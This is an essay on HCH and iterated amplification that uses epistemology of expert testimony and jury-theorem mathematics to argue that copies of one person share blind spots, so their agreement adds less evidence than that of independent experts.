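# Shared errors among copies of one person compared with a community of independent experts

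## What HCH is and why shared errors matter to it

HCH is a thought experiment about how a person could answer questions that are too hard for them alone. The person gets help from copies of themselves, and each copy can get help from further copies. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed it in 2016. HCH became the ideal behind a method for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can judge.

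In HCH, as in weighing testimony, agreement among sources counts for more when the sources are independent, and copies of one person are about as far from independent as sources can get. They had the same schooling and have the same habits of thought, so whatever one of them reliably overlooks, the rest will probably overlook too. A community of experts with different training might do better, though how much better depends on how independent its members are.

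### The definition and a small tree

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of the 2016 text, Christiano (2018) imagines a human called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who has the same machine and can consult another copy, and so on, forming a tree of copies. The copy at the top splits the question into subquestions (decomposition), passes them down and combines the answers.

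This process might never end. If Hugh hands every question to the machine unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a strategy that avoids this. Hugh answers whatever he can himself and splits only the questions that are too complicated, so the subquestions get easier until some copy can answer them.

In an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano used a flight as an everyday example, since its length depends on things like the weather and the congestion at the destination. Suppose Hugh's plane is due at 5:00 on Friday and he wants to know whether he can promise to be at a dinner in town by 7:00. A tree for that question might look like this, with invented numbers:

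| Copy | Question received | Answers from below | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Can I promise to be at dinner by 7:00? | 35 minutes late; one hour | Yes, I should arrive around 6:35 |
| A | How late will Friday's 5:00 flight land? | 10 minutes; 25 minutes | About 35 minutes late |
| A1 | How much delay will Friday's weather cause? | None | 10 minutes |
| A2 | How much delay will congestion at the airport cause? | None | 25 minutes |
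| B | How long is the trip from the plane into town on a Friday evening? | None | One hour |

Nobody in this tree sees all of it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that has run experiments on splitting up questions, describes a basic layout in which each person sees only their own question, the subquestions they have asked and the answers to those. Copy A1 is thinking about the weather and doesn't know about the dinner, and copy B doesn't know that A exists. The top copy learns that the plane will be 35 minutes late but doesn't see the two estimates behind that figure.

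### Why anyone would want this

Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude on proper reflection, an idea people often appeal to but that is hard to define. *Implementing our considered judgment* defines it using an oracle. You get a question and a few days to work on it with all your normal tools. You can also ask the oracle any other question, and it replies with your considered judgment about *that* question, which is whatever you would have written down if you had started with it and gone through the same process.

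Let J be the oracle, a function from questions to answers, and let R[J] be the answers you give when you can consult J. Then J reflects your considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that further reflection, even with the oracle's help, doesn't change your answers. Christiano notes that at least one such J always exists if J can include some randomness, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem (a standard result that certain functions must map some point to itself).

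There can be more than one solution, though, and some could be bad. Another commenter, cousin_it, raised the possibility of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when questions can depend on each other in a circle, and that ruling out a bad solution would take extra work. The dinner tree doesn't have this problem, because its questions run out.

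Another doubt in the earlier post is closer to the subject of shared errors. Christiano wrote that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy probably wouldn't be any better than the child's first reaction. The oracle only returns what a four-year-old would say. Christiano hoped that adults are past some threshold, so that they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" and can use the answer, given a few days. If there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests that adults will get wrong answers too, although Christiano still expected adults' considered judgment to be much wiser than the adults themselves.

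### From the ideal to something that exists

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it requires an unlimited number of copies of one person, and no time can pass for a copy while the copies below it finish. Ought treats HCH as the limit of a family of finite procedures in which a human worker has 15 minutes per task and the whole tree has a fixed limit on calls. When a real worker has to wait for a sub-answer, Ought prefers to have a second worker pick up the first one's notes and continue. This is practical, but it replaces copies of one person with several different people.

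Even a finite tree can be very large. One with 10 levels, where each person has one day and can put 10 questions to the level below, contains about 1.1 billion copies of the same person, who together do about three million years of work. Asked about such a tree, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus.

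Christiano's post also defines versions that replace the perfect machine with an algorithm or a market. In HCHᴾ, an algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Another version uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the output that the human will rate most highly, and a third uses a prediction market. None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm or market inside it. In "strong" HCH, a copy can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted and can refer other copies to it. In the plain version, each consultation is a single question and its answer.

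The best-known attempt to approximate HCH is iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X, which takes the place of the copies. H receives a question, asks X a useful subquestion, gets an answer, asks another subquestion, and then answers the original question. X then learns to predict the answers that H and several copies of X produce together. At first X's answers are worthless and H is effectively working alone. Once X has learned to imitate H's simple answers, H can use its help on slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those as well, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the result approximates a huge team of copies of H.

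One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. It takes about a decade to find out which design was better, so an answer can't be scored quickly. H could instead ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong, and then split each of those questions further. H still has to decide how to trade cost against usefulness, and the authors hope that X learns these value judgments along with the facts.

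Their experiments were much simpler than this. X learned five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program split up the tasks in place of a human. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues said clearly that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that which tasks split usefully is an open question.

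In the 2018 paper, an "independent copy of X" answers each subquestion. The copies are independent in that they work separately, but they can still make the same mistakes because they are copies of one model.

### The other picture: several experts

A homeowner with a damp wall might ask a plumber, who tests the pipes, then a roofer, who inspects the roof, and then a surveyor, who takes moisture readings. She can't check their reasoning, but they trained in different trades and looked at different evidence, so if all three blame the roof, she has a decent reason to believe it.

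Philosophers call her position the novice/expert problem, after Goldman (2001), who asked in *Experts* how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two broad approaches, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people testifying. Goldman and most of those who followed took the second, since experts already know much more about the issue than a layperson does. A layperson can, for example, look at how many other experts agree, but for Goldman the value of that agreement depends on whether the experts are at least partly independent. As a cautionary case, he describes a guru whose followers, "merely his clones", believe whatever the guru believes.

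In HCH, the clones are literal copies of one person, Hugh. Unlike the guru's followers, who adopt his conclusions without thinking, Hugh's copies each think for themselves, but they all have Hugh's mind. That could be better or worse than imitation, depending on what sort of mistakes Hugh makes.

Copies have some advantages over a group of experts. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of one person don't need anyone to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences among them. And if the aim is to work out what *Hugh* would conclude on reflection, another expert's opinions may belong in the tree only as evidence for Hugh to weigh.

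### Slips and blind spots

Some of Hugh's mistakes are slips, errors he makes by chance and would probably not repeat if he met the same question again. Ought illustrates its trees with the question "What is 351 × 5019?", which a person can split into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. If the copy working on 50 × 5019 gets 250,950 but writes down 250,590, the total comes out as 1,761,309 instead of 1,761,669.

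A blind spot is an error the person makes nearly every time he meets a given question or kind of question. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. Most say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 versions of the problem, including some control versions, and asked each time for a first hunch and then a considered answer. They report that both kinds of answer "predominantly remained biased from start to finish". A few people worked out the trick, and from then on even their hunches were correct, but most never did and kept answering wrongly.

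Many errors fall somewhere in between, and you can't tell from a single wrong answer which kind it is. Asking the same person again helps. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 fingerprint examiners comparisons that they had already judged about seven months before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions. A retest by itself shows how much a person's judgment changes from one occasion to the next. Finding blind spots also requires an answer key, because a repeated decision can still be wrong.

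Christiano's earlier definition of HCH holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so that the same few days play out again with only the question and the oracle changed. If that is taken literally, two copies with the same question and no source of randomness would make exactly the same slip. Slips can cancel out only if something varies between the copies, such as chance or the wording of the question.

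### Dividing a question is different from voting on it

The five copies of Hugh in the dinner tree answered five different questions, unlike a jury, where everyone answers the same question and a majority can outvote a member who gets it wrong. Suppose that Hugh always forgets the wait for luggage. Only B's question, about the length of the trip into town, covered that wait, so the other four copies could not outvote B.

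This makes a tree fragile in a way that a jury isn't. Ought notes that if the person at the top makes a serious mistake, the overall answer is wrong no matter how good the work below was. A mistake in the middle can also spread upwards, unless whoever uses the result is careful.

Hugh could put one subquestion to several copies of himself in the tree and take the most common answer, which is roughly what Christiano calls reliability amplification. Questions can also be repeated by accident. Vaniver pointed out that a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. But if forgetting the luggage is one of Hugh's blind spots, nearly all of a hundred copies asked about the trip into town will forget it.

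How does a shared blind spot affect the final answer when most copies work on different questions and many may never meet the kind that Hugh gets wrong? And can anyone restore the diversity that copying removes, with benefits that outweigh the drawbacks, while the result still counts as Hugh's own judgment?

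## What makes a second expert's agreement count as evidence

A homeowner with a damp wall asks a plumber, a roofer and a surveyor, and all three blame the roof. How much more should she believe it than if she had only asked the plumber? Goldman asked whether a novice whose two experts disagree should be swayed by how many other experts are on each side. The novice can also listen to the two experts' arguments, look for biases, and check their credentials and track records.

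An expert who believes whatever another expert believes adds no evidence by agreeing, however reliable both are. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, which makes them exactly as reliable as he is. He finds the opposing view, that every extra expert adds something if they do better than a coin toss, in a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner. In that model, everyone whose opinion has some value pulls your own opinion towards theirs, so the opinion of a guru with a thousand followers is counted a thousand and one times. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

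### Goldman's test

Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y the second. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. To update the odds, you multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if H were true divided by how probable it would be if H were false. If the evidence is that X believes H, the ratio is

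P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

where the upright bar means "given that". If Y believes H too, you also multiply by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

This second ratio measures all the evidence that Y adds. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if the ratio is above 1, which means Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. The guru's follower agrees with him either way, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the follower adds no evidence.

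A follower who agrees with a guru only 40% of the time still adds no evidence if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example with two students, Beth and Chad. Chad rolls a die before answering a logic problem and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is good at logic, Chad will be right more often than not, and nobody can be sure in advance what he'll write. But if you already know Beth's answer, you learn only about the die roll from Chad's.

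Two experts are conditionally independent if, once you fix whether H is true, one's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Each answer is then as strong evidence as it would be alone. Ordinary statistical independence is the wrong requirement here, because experts who are usually right will usually agree. Two people who are each right five times out of six must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time. Goldman's test is weaker than conditional independence, since Y only has to be *somewhat* likelier to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

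Suppose each of the homeowner's three experts would blame the roof with probability 0.8 if it were at fault and 0.2 if it weren't. One yes multiplies the odds that the roof is at fault by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the three are conditionally independent, three yeses multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Starting from even odds, she should now be about 98% sure. If the three always answer alike, the second and third yeses don't change the odds, and she should be 80% sure.

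A minority can also outweigh a majority. Suppose those three always answer alike and blame the roof, while two conditionally independent surveyors with the same error rates say the roof is fine. Together, the three multiply the odds that the roof is at fault by 4, but each of the other two divides those odds by 4. Even odds therefore become 1 to 4, so the roof is probably fine. Goldman's example is that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. He assumes that creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

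Goldman argued that a novice cannot simply assume that experts are independent until she learns otherwise. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him something like the opposite, on the grounds that we may treat a factor as irrelevant when we know nothing about it. Goldman replied that even when two people in a field have never influenced each other, some third person or group has very often influenced them both, and novices can know this. Copies of one person share an entire life of such influences.

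### Can a follower add anything?

David Coady objected in 2006 that followers can be worth listening to. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady takes the probabilities in Goldman's test to measure how rational it is to believe something given your evidence. Learning that somebody follows an expert can change your evidence about the expert. In Coady's example, the people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is a reason to trust her.

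Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be good or to be guessing. Good forecasters are right 90% of the time, and guessers are right half the time. You start out thinking there is a 50% chance of rain, and her forecast of rain raises your estimate to 70%. Then you learn that your neighbour has accepted her forecast. He accepts what good forecasters tell him 80% of the time and what guessers tell him 20% of the time, so his agreement raises your estimate to 82%.

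Coady is right that a follower can add evidence, but the neighbour passes Goldman's test. He agrees with the forecaster about 59% of the time when her forecast of rain is true and 30% of the time when it's false, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters. Coady's objection works against Goldman's broader principle that a wholly dependent opinion shouldn't change your belief at all, but not against the formula.

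Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that even completely dependent beliefs tend to add support. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam on which you are cheating. You can see that Anna has answered "not-p" and that Beth and Chad have both answered "p", but you also know that Chad copied Beth. For Lackey, it matters how he copied her. If he considered whether Beth was reliable and watched for reasons to doubt her, his dependence was autonomous and his answer should count for something. If he parroted her, his answer is worthless, but Lackey thinks we can explain this without any principle about dependence. Someone who would copy anything isn't thinking rationally, so Chad was never Beth's equal as a source.

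Barnett accepts much of this but still thinks we need the principle. Suppose Chad checks Beth's answers before copying them and catches half of her mistakes. If Beth gets 50 out of 60 problems right, and Chad never spoils a correct answer, they will agree on those 50 and on 5 wrong ones. When they agree, they are right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth alone. Chad's agreement adds evidence because he might have disagreed. If he never finds anything to change, their shared answers are right only 83% of the time, however carefully he checked.

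Chad might check only that Beth is generally reliable, without checking her answer. Barnett replies that all the evidence then comes from Chad's good opinion of her. That opinion would be just as useful to you if Chad were ill on the day of the exam and never wrote anything down. The same is true of the neighbour. If you had known all along that he trusted this forecaster, you would have gone to 82% as soon as she forecast rain, and his agreement about the rain would have added nothing.

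Neither reply helps much when the experts are copies of Hugh. A copy who checks another copy's work can catch a slip, but will probably miss an error caused by a blind spot they share. And a copy who vouches for another copy's judgment is relying on that same judgment to do so.

### Agreement without contact

Lackey's cases all involve one person relying on another, but Barnett describes a stranger case in which nobody does. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions all judge it male.

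In Barnett's example, millions of people using one method judge that a chicken is male, and Dawn, using another, judges that it is female. Barnett argues that you should be split evenly between the two, whereas counting heads would make you practically certain that the chicken is male. One method has failed on this chicken, and you have no reason to think it was Dawn's. Even if the millions discovered their method separately and never met, once you know what one of them thinks, you know what they all think. Barnett therefore calls one person's belief completely dependent on another's if, before hearing either, you could be certain that the first person would reach it given that the other had.

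This case is very close to HCH. If several copies of Hugh get the same question and none sees the others' answers, none can be a follower in the ordinary sense. Goldman describes two ways a second expert could come to share the first expert's belief and give a novice more evidence for it. The second expert might bypass the first entirely, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. The copies reach their answers this way. Or the second expert might listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail.

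If Y judges H without relying on X, Y might notice that H is false when X has missed it. A second eyewitness, for example, may have had a better view. But if Hugh has a blind spot about H, a second Hugh will miss whatever the first one missed. The second Hugh is therefore certain to agree whether H is true or false, which is the formal condition for what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector. The term suggests imitation, but Goldman's formula covers anyone whose agreement doesn't depend on whether H is true, so a copy can fit it without imitating anyone.

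Unlike Barnett's chicken-sexers, real copies would also make slips, provided that something varies between them, and this gives a second copy some value. The case of Chad and the die also involves chance, but Chad starts from Beth's finished answer, so he inherits her slips and adds noise of his own. The second Hugh goes back to the question, so if the first Hugh dropped a digit, the second probably won't.

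### Thinking for yourself and thinking differently

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén tries to prove that a group benefits when experts think for themselves. He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' acceptance of the claim doesn't directly influence their own. Autonomous experts can still listen to each other's evidence and arguments. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and judge from the symptoms and test results. This needn't make the second doctor any more accurate, but it benefits whoever hears that the two doctors agree.

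Dellsén compares two groups whose members, individually, are equally likely to accept a claim. In one group the members' opinions are more dependent, so they unanimously accept a claim more often. Dellsén also assumes that when a claim is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it. It follows that agreement in the less dependent group is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption. Dellsén includes it so that neither group knows more than the other. But if the dependent group agrees more often overall and no more often on true claims, all of its extra agreement must be on false ones. You could just as well assume that the two groups agree equally often on false claims. The extra agreement would then all be on true claims, and the dependent group's agreement would be the stronger evidence.

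If experts each accept 80 of 100 true claims and 20 of 100 false ones, two conditionally independent experts will both accept 64 true claims and 4 false ones, so the odds that a claim they both accept is true are 16 to 1. A more dependent pair with the same individual acceptance rates might both accept 64 true claims and 14 false ones, which lowers the odds to about 4.6 to 1. But another pair, equally dependent by Dellsén's measure, might both accept 74 true claims and 4 false ones, which raises the odds to 18.5 to 1. A second version of Dellsén's proof lets the dependent group agree more often on true claims, but it still requires their agreement on false ones to grow by a larger proportion.

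People can share knowledge as well as errors, and copies share both. Each person in the table below has the same individual record as in the last paragraph, and the joint figures are invented except where that record determines them. For the copies of Hugh, 15 of his 20 mistaken yeses are blind spots that both copies share, and the other 5 are slips that the second copy doesn't repeat.

| Pair | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Odds when both say yes |
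|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who always answer alike | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| Two copies of Hugh | 76 | 15 | About 5 to 1 |
| Two conditionally independent experts | 64 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| Two experts with different weak points | 62 | 1 | 62 to 1 |

The bottom row shows that agreement can be even stronger evidence when two people's errors aren't independent. Barnett points out that two people with complementary skills may hardly ever make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent people who are just as reliable. In the extreme case they are never both wrong, and you can be certain of anything they agree on. But they agree less often. The last pair both say yes to 63 of the 200 claims, while the copies of Hugh both say yes to 91.

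All of these pairs could be fully autonomous, so some philosophers now separate two senses of independence, deciding for yourself and approaching the problem from a different perspective. If three roofers who trained under the same teacher each inspect the homeowner's wall alone, and none defers to the others, they are as autonomous as the plumber, the roofer and the surveyor. But if their teacher never taught them about condensation, all three may wrongly blame the roof for it.

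The two kinds of independence are useful for much the same reason. A group is less likely to accept a false claim if someone in it knows a fact that exposes the mistake. An expert who defers leaves their knowledge unused, so the group loses whatever they would have noticed. The loss is greatest when the experts know different things. When they all know the same things, autonomy protects against slips but little else. A varied group gains little from its variety if its members go along with whoever speaks first.

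So contact between experts can improve their opinions even though it makes those opinions dependent. If the plumber can rule out a leaking pipe and the roofer can rule out the roof, they might work out together that the problem is condensation, which neither could have done alone.

The copies of Hugh in the HCH tree are under no pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but none of them has any training that Hugh lacks. Asking more copies the same question is like having one surveyor inspect a wall repeatedly, which will catch a misread meter but not a mistaken belief about what the readings mean.

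### What has to be measured

In the running example, a second copy's agreement multiplies the odds by 4 if all of Hugh's errors are chance slips, and by 1 if they are all blind spots. With the invented figures in the table, it multiplies them by about 1.27. Philosophical argument can show which ratio matters and that keeping the copies apart doesn't guarantee a good one, but it can't establish the ratio for any real person.

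To find out, you need a set of claims that you already know to be true or false. Among the claims the first copy accepted, you compare how often the second copy accepted the true ones with how often it accepted the false ones. Barnett suggests much the same for the two students. If Chad is right five times out of six overall, you can check whether he does better than that on the problems Beth got right. If he does, the two aren't independent, even if neither has copied the other. They may have had the same teacher, who explained some topics well and others badly.

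Barnett notes that dependence is, strictly speaking, a relation between particular opinions, so two people can be independent on one question and completely dependent on the next. A single figure for each pair of people would therefore be too crude. Three copies of Hugh might count as nearly three independent people on long multiplication, where most of his errors are slips, but as barely more than one on the bat-and-ball problem.

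The homeowner can't run this test, because she doesn't know which of the experts' past verdicts were right. She can find out whether they trained together or looked at the same evidence, but Goldman concedes that novices will often have only weak grounds for siding with the majority of experts. Anyone who relies on HCH has a similar problem. HCH is meant to answer questions that are too hard to check, so Hugh's blind spots can only be measured on easier questions, and he may have different ones on the hard questions.

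## What the mathematics of voting says about correlated voters

Goldman's test shows how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's opinion. When a panel votes on one question, we also want to know how often the majority will be right. Mathematicians have studied this since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and elections, and much of what they found applies to a panel of copies of Hugh.

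### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above ½, and that the voters' errors are independent. If n people vote, and n is odd so that there are no ties, the majority is right with probability

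P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Condorcet's theorem is that P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time.

To see why, add two voters to a panel. They can only change the result if a single vote separated the two sides. Then they either rescue a wrong majority, by both being right, or ruin a right one, by both being wrong. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the net gain, which in slightly different notation is

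P(n + 2) − P(n) = (2p − 1) × C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n + 1)/2)

Only the first factor can be negative. Each extra pair of voters therefore makes the majority more likely to be right if voters are usually right, and less likely if they are usually wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, point out that under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, 100,000 people who are each right 51% of the time would have a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. They don't believe this of any real electorate, mainly because they doubt that voters are independent. Copies of Hugh satisfy the theorem's assumption of equal accuracy better than any real jury could, but they fit its assumption of independence badly.

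### The effective number of votes

The error correlation ρ measures how far two voters are from independence. If both have accuracy p, then

ρ = [P(both right) − p²] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

This is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right and wrong together.

Now score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has the same variance (the average squared distance from its mean), σ² = p(1 − p). The average of the n scores is the share of the panel that is right. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance of that share is

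[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

where the first term comes from the individual voters and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. With m independent voters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples of people who resemble each other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies it to panels of language models.

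| Error correlation ρ | 3 voters | 11 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in practice, halves the value of a hundred voters. At a correlation of 0.5, the first few members of a panel provide almost all the value it can offer.

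In the comparison of pairs of experts, which uses invented figures, two copies of Hugh judged 200 claims. Each was wrong about 40 claims, and they were both wrong about 31. Their ρ is therefore about 0.72, so the pair counts as 1.16 votes, and adding more copies would never raise the total above 1.4. The two experts with different weak points were both wrong about only 3 claims. Their ρ is about −0.16, so they count as 2.4 votes, slightly more than the number of people.

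Where does the correlation come from if the copies never talk? Suppose that on question k each copy has probability pₖ of being right, and that the copies' slips are independent of each other. Then both are right with probability pₖ², and averaging over questions gives, as Fortuna and Bertalanič note,

ρ = variance of pₖ ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where p is now the average of the pₖ. So the correlation between copies depends entirely on how unevenly their difficulties are spread. If Hugh found every question equally hard, his errors would all be slips and ρ would be 0. If he always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, ρ would be 1.

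### Averaging estimates

Some questions ask for a number, and then a panel would usually average its answers. Suppose each copy's error has mean b (the bias) and variance σ², with correlation ρ between copies. The expected squared error of the average is

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

More copies shrink only the last term. They leave the squared bias and ρσ² exactly as they were.

Suppose Hugh estimates how long it takes to get into town from various airports. He always forgets to allow for luggage, so his estimates are 15 minutes too short on average and b² = 225. His errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so σ² = 400. Half of this variance is common to all copies of Hugh, because they share his mistaken ideas about particular cities. One Hugh has an expected squared error of 625, or a typical error of 25 minutes. Averaging the estimates of four Hughs reduces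 the typical error to about 22 minutes, and averaging those of a million reduces it to 20.6.

The first two terms differ only in whether the shared error is the same for every question. Forgetting the luggage shifts every estimate, while a mistaken idea about traffic in Lisbon shifts only the estimates for Lisbon. For any one airport, both are bias, and Fortuna and Bertalanič also write the formula this way, with a separate bias for each question and a remainder that falls as 1/n.

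Different people can reduce the shared terms, but only if their biases differ. Four travellers whose average errors are −15, −5, +5 and +15 minutes have no bias as a group. If their other errors are independent and as large as Hugh's, averaging their estimates brings the typical error down to 10 minutes. But if all four forget the luggage, their average keeps the full 15-minute bias, however much they differ in other ways.

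### Ladha's result

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be right more often than its average member when votes are correlated. Kaniovski describes Ladha's condition for this as an upper limit on the average correlation.

You can derive a limit of this kind from the effective number of votes. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, caps how often an average can fall far below its expected value. Applied to the share of the panel that is right, it guarantees that the majority beats a single member whenever

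effective number of votes > [p ÷ (p − ½)]²

For people who are right 69% of the time, the right-hand side is about 13. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a huge panel has this guarantee only if ρ is below about 0.076. For people who are right 90% of the time, ρ must be below about 0.2. A panel without the guarantee may still do better than its members, as three independent voters do.

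*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha with showing that negative dependence across groups can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. For example, suppose three people each get a different third of all questions wrong, with no overlap. Each is right only 67% of the time, but on every question two of them are right, so the majority is always correct. If their errors were independent, the majority would be correct 74% of the time.

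Positive correlation can also make a majority less accurate than its members. If three people are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.5, one of Kaniovski's formulas gives the following results for 1,000 questions: all three are right on 432, exactly two on 144, exactly one on 216 and none on 208. The majority is right on 576, fewer than the 600 that each person gets right. When one person disagrees with the other two, that person is right more often than not, so the vote discards more right answers than wrong ones.

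### Common causes

Keeping copies of Hugh apart doesn't make their errors independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes in general aren't independent because they have common causes, meaning anything that affects two or more voters at once, such as shared evidence, a shared method or a hot room.

Dietrich and Spiekermann use the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. Nearly all the advisers will be wrong together if the banks' published accounts look healthier than the banks are, or if the advisers all rely on a theory that underestimates how likely loans are to go bad together. Once you hold the accounts, the theory and every other common cause fixed, the advisers' remaining errors are independent, because nothing else links them.

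This makes independence more plausible, but it makes it harder to assume that p is above ½. Averaged over all questions, the advisers may well be right more often than not, but on the question where the accounts are misleading, they probably are not. The two assumptions are therefore hard to justify together, because independence is plausible only if you hold a lot fixed, and doing so makes it implausible that p is above ½.

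A different theorem, from *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), avoids the conflict. It assumes that each voter is right with probability p above ½ on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, and that votes are independent once the problem is fixed. As the group grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones, so its accuracy converges to the share of problems that are easy. If easy problems outnumber hard ones, larger groups still do better, but they don't become infallible.

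A large jury converges on whatever its shared evidence and dispositions support. Experts on a panel share the evidence they all saw and any training they have in common, while copies of Hugh also share everything else about him. A second expert may read misleading accounts more sceptically than the first, but if the accounts contain no trace of the problem and the experts have nothing else to go on, a varied panel will be as wrong as a panel of copies of Hugh.

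### A person who is right 69% of the time

Suppose Hugh is right 90% of the time on 70% of problems and 20% of the time on the other 30%. Overall he is right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the time. The table compares majorities of his copies with majorities of independent people who are also right 69% of the time.

| Voters | Copies, easy problems | Copies, hard problems | Copies, overall | Independent people |
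|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Three copies are slightly more accurate than one, but each pair added after that makes the panel less accurate. Voting corrects Hugh's slips on the easy problems, but on the hard ones the majority outvotes the occasional copy who happens to get the answer right.

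The formula for adding two voters shows why the losses eventually exceed the gains. Going from one copy to three gains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 5.0 percentage points on the easy problems and loses 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.16 = 2.9 points on the hard ones. With every further pair, the loss grows relative to the gain by a factor of 0.16/0.09, or about 1.8, so the second pair already loses slightly more than it gains. Three copies already correct most of the errors that voting can correct on the easy problems, but they still get some hard problems right by luck, and adding more copies makes that less likely.

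Dietrich and Spiekermann warn about this case. Their theorem requires hard problems to mirror easy ones, so a person who is right 90% of the time on easy problems would have to be right 10% of the time on hard ones. Then more copies would always help, and the panel's accuracy would climb from 66% towards 70%. More copies would also always help if Hugh were *never* right on the hard problems, since he would have no correct answers there to lose. Extra copies do harm on problems that he usually, but not always, gets wrong.

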